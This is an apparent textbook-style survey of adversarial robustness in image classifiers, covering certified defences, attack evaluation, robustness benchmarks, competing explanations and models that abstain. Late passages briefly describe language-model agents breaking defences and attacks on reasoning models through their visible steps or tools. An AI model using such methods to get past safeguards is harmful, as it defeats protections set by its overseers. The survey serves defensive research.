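Adversarial training does not prove anything about the finished model, and a better attack may still lower its measured robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every network. Certified defences instead prove a lower bound on it.

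Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed one such defence, randomised smoothing, in 2019. It can use any classifier. The defender makes thousands of copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation *σ* for every colour value. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every input within a distance of

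*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not the maximum change per pixel. If the defender knows only *p*₁, the worst case is that all the other votes go to one other class. Then *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁ and the formula simplifies to *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

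The proof works because changing the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. After a small change, most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, and the classifier labels points in the overlap as before. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from the rest, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Moving it a distance *d* lowers the winning label's share from *p*₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/*σ*). The share reaches one half when *d* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*₁), which is the radius.

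Suppose the defender sets *σ* = 0.5 and the classifier labels 9,300 of 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph as "cat". Allowing for sampling error, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.92. Since Φ⁻¹(0.92) is about 1.405, the radius is 0.5 × 1.405 = 0.70. No change shorter than 0.70 in Euclidean length can alter the vote, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. A change half that long could reduce the share for "cat" to about 76 per cent.

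A radius of 0.70 is small for an image with 3,072 colour values. Spread evenly, it allows a change of about 3 steps out of 255 in each value. The usual CIFAR-10 test allows 8 steps in each value, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74 if every value changes by the full amount. Even if the classifier had labelled all 10,000 copies "cat", the allowance for sampling error would have limited the certified radius to about 1.60. A defender can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but the classifier will then make more mistakes because it has to recognise cats in noisier pictures.

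The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the vote goes to "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the defender can certify the wrong label in the same way. Goodfellow notes that the test set attack therefore works against both certified and adversarially trained models.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Most researchers compare defences on a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench*. The table gives the leaderboard's best results as of May 2026, with two ordinary models for comparison.

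| Images and largest change per colour value | Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | Best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | Best defended | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | Best defended | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary | 76.52% | 0.00% |

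Going from 0 to nearly 74 per cent is an achievement, but progress has been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 per cent for the original network of Mądry and colleagues to 71 per cent for the best one six years later. The current leader dates from 2024. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, it was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

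More computing power probably won't close the gap. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources spent on training it, and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best methods exactly, which suggests that the results depend on small details of the training set-up.

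Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used their scaling laws to choose a more efficient combination of model size and data, and needed 20 per cent less training computation than the previous record holder. The same laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will grow slowly and level off at about 90 per cent.

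To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimate that human performance also levels off near 90 per cent, because some of the attacked images no longer show what their labels say. If that is right, a change of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images to keep their labels, and a perfect score would be meaningless. The estimate also puts the best model about 16 percentage points below human performance, so people can still correctly classify many images that fool the model.

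### How researchers test a defence

Anyone who measures the robust accuracy of their own defence also has to attack it, and it is easy to do this badly. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70 per cent accuracy, measured only against the one-step attack, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can already turn every image into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier could do much better than guess.

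*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) recommends routinely checking that accuracy collapses when the attacker may change an image enough to turn it into a grey rectangle. It also recommends comparing weak and strong attacks, because a truly robust model's accuracy should not fall much under the stronger attack.

Many defences failed because they only masked the model's gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten shades of grey before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and can't guide an attack. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this kind of masking "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They attacked such defences by including the rounding when they computed the model's answer but ignoring it when they computed the gradient. A rounded image is close to the original, so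 the resulting gradient is accurate enough to guide the attack.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists other forms of the effect. Some defences add randomness, which an attacker can average out over many runs. Others make the gradients so small or so large that the computation breaks down. The paper also describes a subtler fault in the gradients, which inflates robust accuracy too but can be missed by the usual checks for obfuscation.

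Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference that were claimed, without a proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the nine, and its reported accuracy held up when these independent experts tried to break it, which is probably the best evidence in its favour. Gilmer and colleagues, who are critical of this research programme, count 18 defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown by 2018 to be weaker than first reported.

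Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences whose designers had tried to run adaptive attacks, and circumvented all of them. Surviving its designer's own adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. Some defences of the period may still have held, since Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for their teaching value.

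AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, is meant to remove the designer's judgement from the test. It runs four attacks whose step sizes are set automatically, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. At least one of them uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows why one attack isn't enough. A defended CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. Ordinary projected gradient descent reduced that to 29. The first AutoAttack component reduced it to 27, and the second exposed one more error.

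RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues say that defences outside these limits, except provable ones such as randomised smoothing, often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite outsiders to submit better attacks.

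One of these attacks changed the top of the leaderboard. A method called MeanSparse adds to a trained model a component that removes small variations in the model's internal signals. Its designers added it to the leading CIFAR-10 model, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack of the kind Athalye and colleagues had developed then brought accuracy down to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original model's score.

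Errors can be much larger for models outside the RobustBench rules. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a small network, placed in front of a classifier, that made gradient attacks ineffective even though its gradients were computable. Attacks that use only the model's outputs could get around it, but they too failed when the researchers combined several such models and picked among them at random. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so it can badly overestimate the robustness of such a defence. The paper also cites earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues, who found models with good AutoAttack scores and almost no accuracy under adaptive attack.

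Adaptive attacks take expert time, and there are thousands of defence papers. Carlini and colleagues therefore built AutoAdvExBench in 2025 to measure whether language-model agents could do the work. Their agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises with clean code, but only 13 per cent of defences from real research projects. A stronger language model broke 54 per cent of the exercises and 21 per cent of the real defences. Research code is often messy, and getting it to run is much of the job. The models tested date from early 2025, and later models are far better at long programming tasks, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

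Adaptive evaluations of filters and other safeguards for language models have had similar results, with many defences performing much worse than their designers first reported.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Many of these defences make a model less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2 per cent accurate on such images after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent accurate after adversarial training.

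For example, suppose a certain pixel has an average value of 0.55 in pictures of sevens and 0.45 in pictures of threes. It is a poor clue by itself, but a classifier that combines hundreds of such pixels can be very accurate. An attacker with an *ε* of 0.1 can move all of them from the average for a seven to the average for a three. To be robust, the classifier has to ignore them and rely on pixels whose averages differ by more, so it loses whatever accuracy the ignored pixels provided.

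Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the accuracy of 186 defended models on unaltered images with that of ordinary models, matched for design where possible. On ImageNet the defended models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-10 the average difference was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match and the usual limit on changes to each colour value. On CIFAR-100 it was 14 points, though only ten models had an exact match. The averages are approximate because he took many of the ordinary models' scores from published papers that used their own training recipes.

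The gap is smaller for recent models, but the RobustBench table understates it because the ordinary models listed there are fairly old designs. In that table, the best defended CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary one, and the best defended ImageNet model is ahead. The same defended models are 5.8 and 12.4 points behind the best ordinary models that Bunzel lists, which score 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 91 per cent on ImageNet.

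Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences raised the error rate on the ordinary test set. They see this as a security problem in its own right, because extra mistakes make the test set attack easier, in which an attacker tries ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Based on Mądry and colleagues' figures, the average number of tries needed falls from about 21 to 8.

How much this matters depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Today's best defended CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 6.3 per cent, and the best ordinary one has an error rate of 0.5 per cent. An attacker who can send 10,000 images makes the defended model wrong about 99.8 per cent of the time and the ordinary one about 98 per cent of the time, so neither is usable. But an attacker with a single attempt succeeds one time in sixteen against the defended model and one time in two hundred against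 the ordinary one. The objection is therefore strongest where attempts are few or risky.

A defender who expects both honest users and attackers can estimate which model to use. Goodfellow suggests choosing the one with the higher accuracy on the expected mixture. If a defence loses *c* points on unaltered inputs and gains *g* points on attacked ones, it is worth having when the attacked share of inputs is above

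*c* / (*c* + *g*)

This is 5.8 / (5.8 + 73.7), or about 7 per cent, for the two CIFAR-10 models just compared, assuming the ordinary one gets every attacked image wrong. On ImageNet it is about 17 per cent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that attackers start from random images and stay within *ε*. If they instead send unaltered images that the model already gets wrong, *g* is zero or less and the defence is not justified, however common attacks are.

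The answer also depends on an estimate of robust accuracy that may be wrong. Goodfellow's own example was adversarial logit pairing, a defence that was worthwhile only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1 per cent of ImageNet inputs. He warned that a better attack could change the result. A month later, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported cutting the defence's accuracy under attack to 0.6 per cent.

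### Protection against other kinds of change

A model that resists one set of changes may not resist another. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against changes limited per pixel. It also kept good accuracy when they again attacked it with projected gradient descent but limited the Euclidean length of the change instead. That result probably overstated the network's robustness, because Gilmer and colleagues cite later work by Sharma and Chen, who fooled the same network with small changes measured in other ways. Gilmer and colleagues then fooled it with lines and altered backgrounds.

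More recent models have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under three measures of perturbation size. All ten were entered in the category that limits the change to each colour value. The paper concludes that testing with only one measure can hide a model's worst failures.

Adversarial training has mixed results on natural changes to images. Croce and colleagues applied heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary model labelled 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models scored 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, and training against small changes to individual pixels evidently did not prepare the models for that.

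Fog is an unfavourable example, though. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. One large model trained against perturbations that change each colour value by no more than a set limit scores 82.8 per cent on the RobustBench test of common corruptions, compared with 73.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Methods designed for such damage do better, and the best reaches 92.8 per cent. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained model scores slightly lower than an ordinary one (36.1 against 39.5 per cent), though the two have different designs.

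Each new kind of change added to the set *S*, such as fog, lines or rotations, makes the inner maximisation harder and increases the computation needed for training. The guarantee still covers only the changes that somebody thought to include. A spammer who writes a new message isn't changing an existing one, so it is unclear what *S* should contain in that case.

Goodfellow accepts most of this. He calls the bounded game the fruit fly of adversarial machine learning, a simple subject for basic research that was never meant to represent a practical attack. He also says that readers have misunderstood the purpose of *ε*. Ideally, researchers would test a classifier on every possible image. They limit the change only because they need to know the right label, so he argues that they should make *ε* as large as they can without altering what the image shows.

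Researchers limit the change to each pixel for the same purpose. Goodfellow found an MNIST four and nine that were only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another four farther, by 4.8, but it was still plainly a four. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the noise is 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. This measure lets researchers test much larger changes and still be sure of the label.

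This defends the research well but gives up part of the original claim, because studying bounded perturbations can be scientifically useful without protecting any system in use. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that Goodfellow and his 2014 co-authors had hoped a solution to this toy problem would carry over to others. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the measure used in the test, and they did not seem to carry over. Later results on fog and other corruptions are a little more encouraging, but they concern accidental damage, and an attacker would choose whichever kind of change the model handles worst.

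## The case for reducing ordinary errors

A defender could try to make the model better at handling all kinds of changes to its inputs, instead of training it against one kind. Gilmer and colleagues defend this approach, except for Goodfellow, who dissents in the same paper. The others regard an adversarial example as an ordinary mistake that somebody happened to find, whether by solving an optimisation problem or by pointing a phone at a traffic cone. Their remedy is a model that makes fewer mistakes over a wider range of realistic inputs.

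Some researchers suggest testing classifiers on held-out transformations, which are kinds of changes not used in training. An engineer might train a classifier on blurred, shifted and rotated pictures, then test it on pictures with lines drawn across them. The held-out transformation stands in for whatever a real attacker will think of. Counting mistakes on random samples is also much easier than finding the worst case, where the score depends on how good the attack was.

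A low score on such a test would be enough to show that the model is vulnerable. If random lines fool it one time in nine, a patient attacker with no expertise will eventually fool it, and so will an expert who is free to draw the same lines. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is secure, as Gilmer and colleagues concede, because random changes fool models less often than deliberately chosen ones.

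### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The ordinary-error view has to explain why a model that is nearly always right would misclassify a point very close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies this question using a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which.

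Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving each altered point back onto its own sphere after every step so that it still belonged to its original class.

The attack found mistakes anyway, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere. That is very close for this space, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

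Gilmer, Metz and colleagues put the network's error rate at less than one in 10 million, and "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" later put it below one in 100 million. Testing 20 million points without finding an error can't establish the second figure, but a simpler network in the same study makes it plausible. That network squares and adds its inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and its parameters show whether each axis has an acceptable length. After training on a million points, most of the axes had unacceptable lengths, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the effects of axes that are too long and too short cancel out. An attacker avoids this cancellation by moving the point towards the axes with unacceptable lengths.

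With 50 million training points, the simpler network got every axis right and had no adversarial examples, so enough data, with a suitable model, can remove them. But the result was fragile. When the researchers started a network from a perfect solution and trained it on a million points, its average loss fell as usual, yet within 1,000 training steps the attack could find mistakes again.

### Why a rare mistake can be close to everything

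Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of a sphere's surface wrong, and all the mistakes are in a cap around one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else. On an ordinary globe, the cap starts 98 per cent of the way from the centre to the pole, and most of the surface is far from it.

In 500 dimensions, almost all of a unit sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever pole one picks, because each point's length of 1 is spread across 500 coordinates. A typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap that contains 1 per cent of the surface starts only about 0.10 from the plane of the equator, so it is close to nearly every point.

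Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that no classifier can do much better than this. If *μ* is the share of the inner sphere that the model gets wrong and *n* is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bound holds for any model, and the networks they trained came close to it. On this problem, then, the only way to push mistakes much farther away is to make fewer of them.

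Reducing ordinary errors is an inefficient way to raise the limit. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, from one in 100 to one in 10 million, raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.23.

The argument is weaker for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. The same paper constructs a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST digits that covers 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of a real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent were at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so a classifier could in principle put all its errors at the far end of one of those few directions, although real classifiers don't. Robustness on MNIST could therefore improve a good deal before the ordinary error rate had to fall.

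### Mistakes in random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the argument to real images, using a different kind of ordinary error. They took a photograph that the model classified correctly, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every colour value, and measured the share *μ* of noisy copies that the model misclassified.

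Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation *σ*, however many pixels the image has. The distance from the clean photograph to the nearest mistake is then

*d* = −*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

This is the certificate formula for randomised smoothing from the previous section, used in reverse. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest mistake is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 from the original, because the noise in all 3,072 colour values adds up. The noisy copy looks grainy to a person, but the model usually classifies it correctly, while the nearest mistake is more than twenty times closer and looks like the original.

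The formula also shows how slowly the distance grows as mistakes become rarer:

| Share of inputs the model gets wrong | Limit on average distance, spheres in 500 dimensions | Distance with a flat boundary and noise of *σ* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far off the formula was. For each test image they found the noise level that produced 1 per cent errors and compared it with the nearest mistake that projected gradient descent could find. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most images fell close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, the model called 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies a miniature poodle. The formula put the nearest "poodle" at 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189.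 (An attack that would accept any wrong label found a mistake at 0.024, so the fit is only rough.)

A theorem about Gaussian distributions removes the need to assume a flat boundary for images that are already noisy. For any classifier, it guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover the clean image to which the noise was added, and the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception there. It resists small changes to clean digits but is no better than an ordinary network in noise.

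If the two kinds of mistake are the same phenomenon, reducing one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy images, and that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attack. Training on random noise barely helped in the 2014 experiment, but that noise was only as large as the attack. Ford and colleagues used noise many times larger, which, according to the formula, is necessary for random noise to reach the same mistakes.

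They also tested several defences that others had broken, including ones that compress the image or reduce its number of colours. None improved accuracy on noisy images, so this quick test would have revealed their weakness before anyone wrote an adaptive attack.

Reducing errors on noisy images was itself difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on its training set but 77.5 per cent on new images with the same noise. An ImageNet model trained on noise correctly classified 57 per cent of very noisy images, but only 10 per cent of the same images after ordinary file compression, with no attacker involved. In one case, the model recognised a space shuttle with 99 per cent confidence but classified the compressed image as a submarine, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart.

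### Features that people do not see

This section has so far treated adversarial examples as failures that should become rarer as models improve. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of them come from something the model has learned correctly.

They call any function *f* of the image *x* a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label *y*, meaning that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero when the labels are +1 and −1. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. The faint pixels in the previous section's example of threes and sevens are non-robust features.

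Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that improves its predictions, with no preference for features people recognize, such as a dog's ears. If faint patterns in the image are also predictive, the model will use them, and an attacker can then flip them without changing anything a person would notice.

To show that such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. Each change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or roughly two steps out of 255 in each colour value if spread evenly. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people.

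They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test set, with unaltered pictures and correct labels:

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random labels, images altered to match | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Systematically shifted labels, images altered to match | 43.7% | 64.4% |

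Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because every picture of a given animal had the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would have learned to label all dogs as another class, and would have got almost no ordinary photographs of dogs right. To get 43.7 per cent right, the network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned must apply to ordinary photographs.

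This is a problem for the ordinary-error view, because if models owe part of their accuracy to patterns that an attacker can flip, training for higher accuracy won't discourage the use of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept mainly robust features. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust classifier, so the training method can't be the only source of the vulnerability.

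### The replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies together in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a second mechanism in the experiment with random labels. The attack may shift visible features slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from small changes if they are consistent. He showed that this could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy on the simplified ImageNet. This mechanism can't explain the result with shifted labels, where the visible features still point firmly to the wrong answer.

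Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushed one CIFAR-10 network towards a wrong label for an image while keeping the predictions of ten separately trained networks correct. It fooled its target 98.6 per cent of the time, but fooled a new network into giving the same wrong label only 0.8 per cent of the time. The standard attack did so 52.1 per cent of the time.

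He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on his examples scored 2.5 per cent on the real test set, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations. A network trained on standard attacks of the same size scored 23.7 per cent, well below the original 43.7, and gave the shifted label more often than the true one. How much a network relies on the hidden patterns evidently depends on the details of the attack.

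Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that they had never denied that adversarial examples could be bugs, only claimed that fixing the bugs would leave the examples that exploit fragile patterns. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples, from which a new network learns nothing, don't transfer between models either. That fits their explanation that separately trained models fail on the same images because they have learned the same fragile patterns.

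Later work has mostly refined the idea of a non-robust feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones outside supervised training, the setting in which Ilyas and colleagues found them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

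The two explanations are largely compatible. Ford and colleagues describe where the mistakes are, and Ilyas and colleagues explain why training puts the boundary there. They differ over the remedy. According to Ilyas and colleagues' account, a defender has to specify which patterns the model should ignore, as adversarial training does, because accuracy on ordinary photographs will never provide that information.

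### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and colleagues argue that making mistakes in a larger volume of the input space can only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow replies in his own subsection that the volume is usually irrelevant. He argues that honest users are affected by how often they encounter mistakes, while security depends on whether mistakes are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether the attacker can repeat them.

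His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered image for a given image, label and *ε*. Each altered image is a single point, so even the altered images for a whole test set have no volume. A defender who measured only volume would therefore miss them, although an undefended model gets most of them wrong and an attacker can compute each one in a single step.

The spheres experiment supports this argument. The network's mistakes took up less than a ten-millionth of the data, yet a standard attack found one near a random starting point. The low error rate would have stopped an attacker who submitted random points, but it did not stop one who had the gradients.

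An attacker with no access to the target needs mistakes that other models also make, and Nakkiran's result suggests that these are the ones built on predictive patterns. A defender who removed only the errors peculiar to one network would therefore leave the mistakes most useful to that attacker. Goodfellow concludes that a lower error rate delays the test set attack but cannot defeat it, because the attacker can repeat a single mistake indefinitely. The delay is still useful where attempts are few or risky.

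### Larger models and longer reasoning

Developers have reduced ordinary errors mainly by using larger models, more data and more computation. If adversarial examples are ordinary errors, the same methods should make attacks fail more often. For small photographs, the gains have been small relative to the resources used, as the scaling laws in the previous section showed.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and colleagues tested language models on classification tasks such as spam detection. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless they had also had some adversarial training, which is training against attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples in this training to become robust, but more computation. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computation, and their gains outpaced the defender's for every model in the study,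 though the trends leave open the possibility that much larger models would reverse this.

Giving models more computation when they answer has produced more encouraging results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason step by step before they reply. On many tasks, the attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, in some cases almost never, although nobody had trained the models against those particular attacks. The ordinary-error view predicts this kind of general improvement. The main exceptions were requests where the rules were ambiguous, which more reasoning can't resolve. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to reason less or to reason unproductively.

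In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Tong Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit from longer reasoning in smaller, openly available models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker could see or exploit the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less secure, because every extra step was another place for something to go wrong. Hiding the steps is only a partial fix. Attackers can sometimes extract them, and they can also attack a model through the outside tools it calls while it reasons.

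## The case for letting the model decline

A home assistant that mishears a name might text a private message to the wrong person. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* to argue that a model should detect when its answer is uncertain. The assistant could then ask its owner to confirm, which takes a few seconds. The damage comes from confident mistakes, where the model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer. Brown and colleagues want systems that never make such mistakes, whatever the input.

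Never giving a wrong answer is in one respect easier than always giving the right one, because a classifier that may decline can skip ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred photo of an animal that could be a cat or a dog. Brown and colleagues still suspect that this is possible only for tasks where people agree on the right answer.

### Coverage and error

A selective classifier is a model that may decline to answer, an idea that goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines one as an ordinary classifier *h* together with a set *S* of inputs. The selective classifier returns *h*'s label for inputs in *S* and abstains on all others.

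The simplest way to choose *S* is with a confidence threshold. The classifier computes a probability for every label but returns the most probable label only if its probability is at least some number, such as 0.9. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers the error rate if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

The table shows how this might look for a classifier that mislabels 200 of 10,000 ordinary images. The figures are invented for illustration.

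| Confidence threshold | Images answered (coverage) | Mistakes | Error rate among answered images | Mistakes as a share of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 (100%) | 200 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 9,700 (97%) | 110 | 1.1% | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 9,200 (92%) | 46 | 0.5% | 0.0046 |
| 0.99 | 8,000 (80%) | 10 | 0.13% | 0.001 |

The strictest threshold removes 190 of the 200 mistakes, but it also withholds 1,810 correct answers. That trade-off is reasonable for a door lock that can fall back on a PIN, but not for sorting holiday photographs.

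A confidence threshold can't help if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked in 2014 had an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. With that average, at least three quarters of the wrong answers must have had a confidence above 90 per cent, so a threshold at that level would have accepted them.

### Bird, bicycle or abstain

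In September 2018 Brown and colleagues at Google announced a contest to find out whether anyone could build a classifier that made no confident mistakes. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. They chose it because people do it reliably and ordinary models can do it perfectly on ordinary photographs, but it is too hard to solve without machine learning.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposes a contest in which a defender submits a model that takes any image and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker submits pictures of birds or bicycles, and the defence fails if the model labels even one of them as the other object. The contest sets no limit *ε* on how much an attacker can change an image. Brown and Olsson suggest that attackers might photograph real birds, render them with 3D software, paste images together or use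 a generative model. Attackers also have the defender's source code, training code and trained parameters.

At least three people would judge each attacking image, and it would count only if all of them were certain that it contained one of the two objects and not the other. The object would also have to be real, complete, unobstructed and large in the frame. These rules exclude a painting of a bird, a bicycle half hidden by a hedge, and a bird riding a bicycle.

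A model could meet the main goal by never answering, so the organisers planned to require correct answers on at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean images. A model could decline the other 20 per cent, along with every image an attacker sent. It would also have to withstand every attack already submitted. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers who broke defences.

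Each team could submit ten attacks a day, or 900 over the 90 days. This limit was meant to reduce the human judges' workload. It would hardly have protected the models, because an attacker with a complete copy of the model can test millions of pictures in private and submit only one that works.

The contest's rules are strict about mistakes but let a model decline attackers' images without penalty. A defender might therefore do well by answering only pictures that closely resembled the contest's own collection. That could be acceptable for a face-recognition lock, whose owner can try again in better light. It would be much less useful in a car that encounters an unusual bicycle, since the car still has to act.

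### The warm-up

The organisers wanted defenders to beat a fixed set of attacks first. SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, produced 1,000 of the images. Another 1,000 came from trying many rotations and shifts and keeping the worst results. A further 100 came from the boundary attack described earlier, which moves along the boundary between two labels. The organisers later added common corruptions such as noise and blur.

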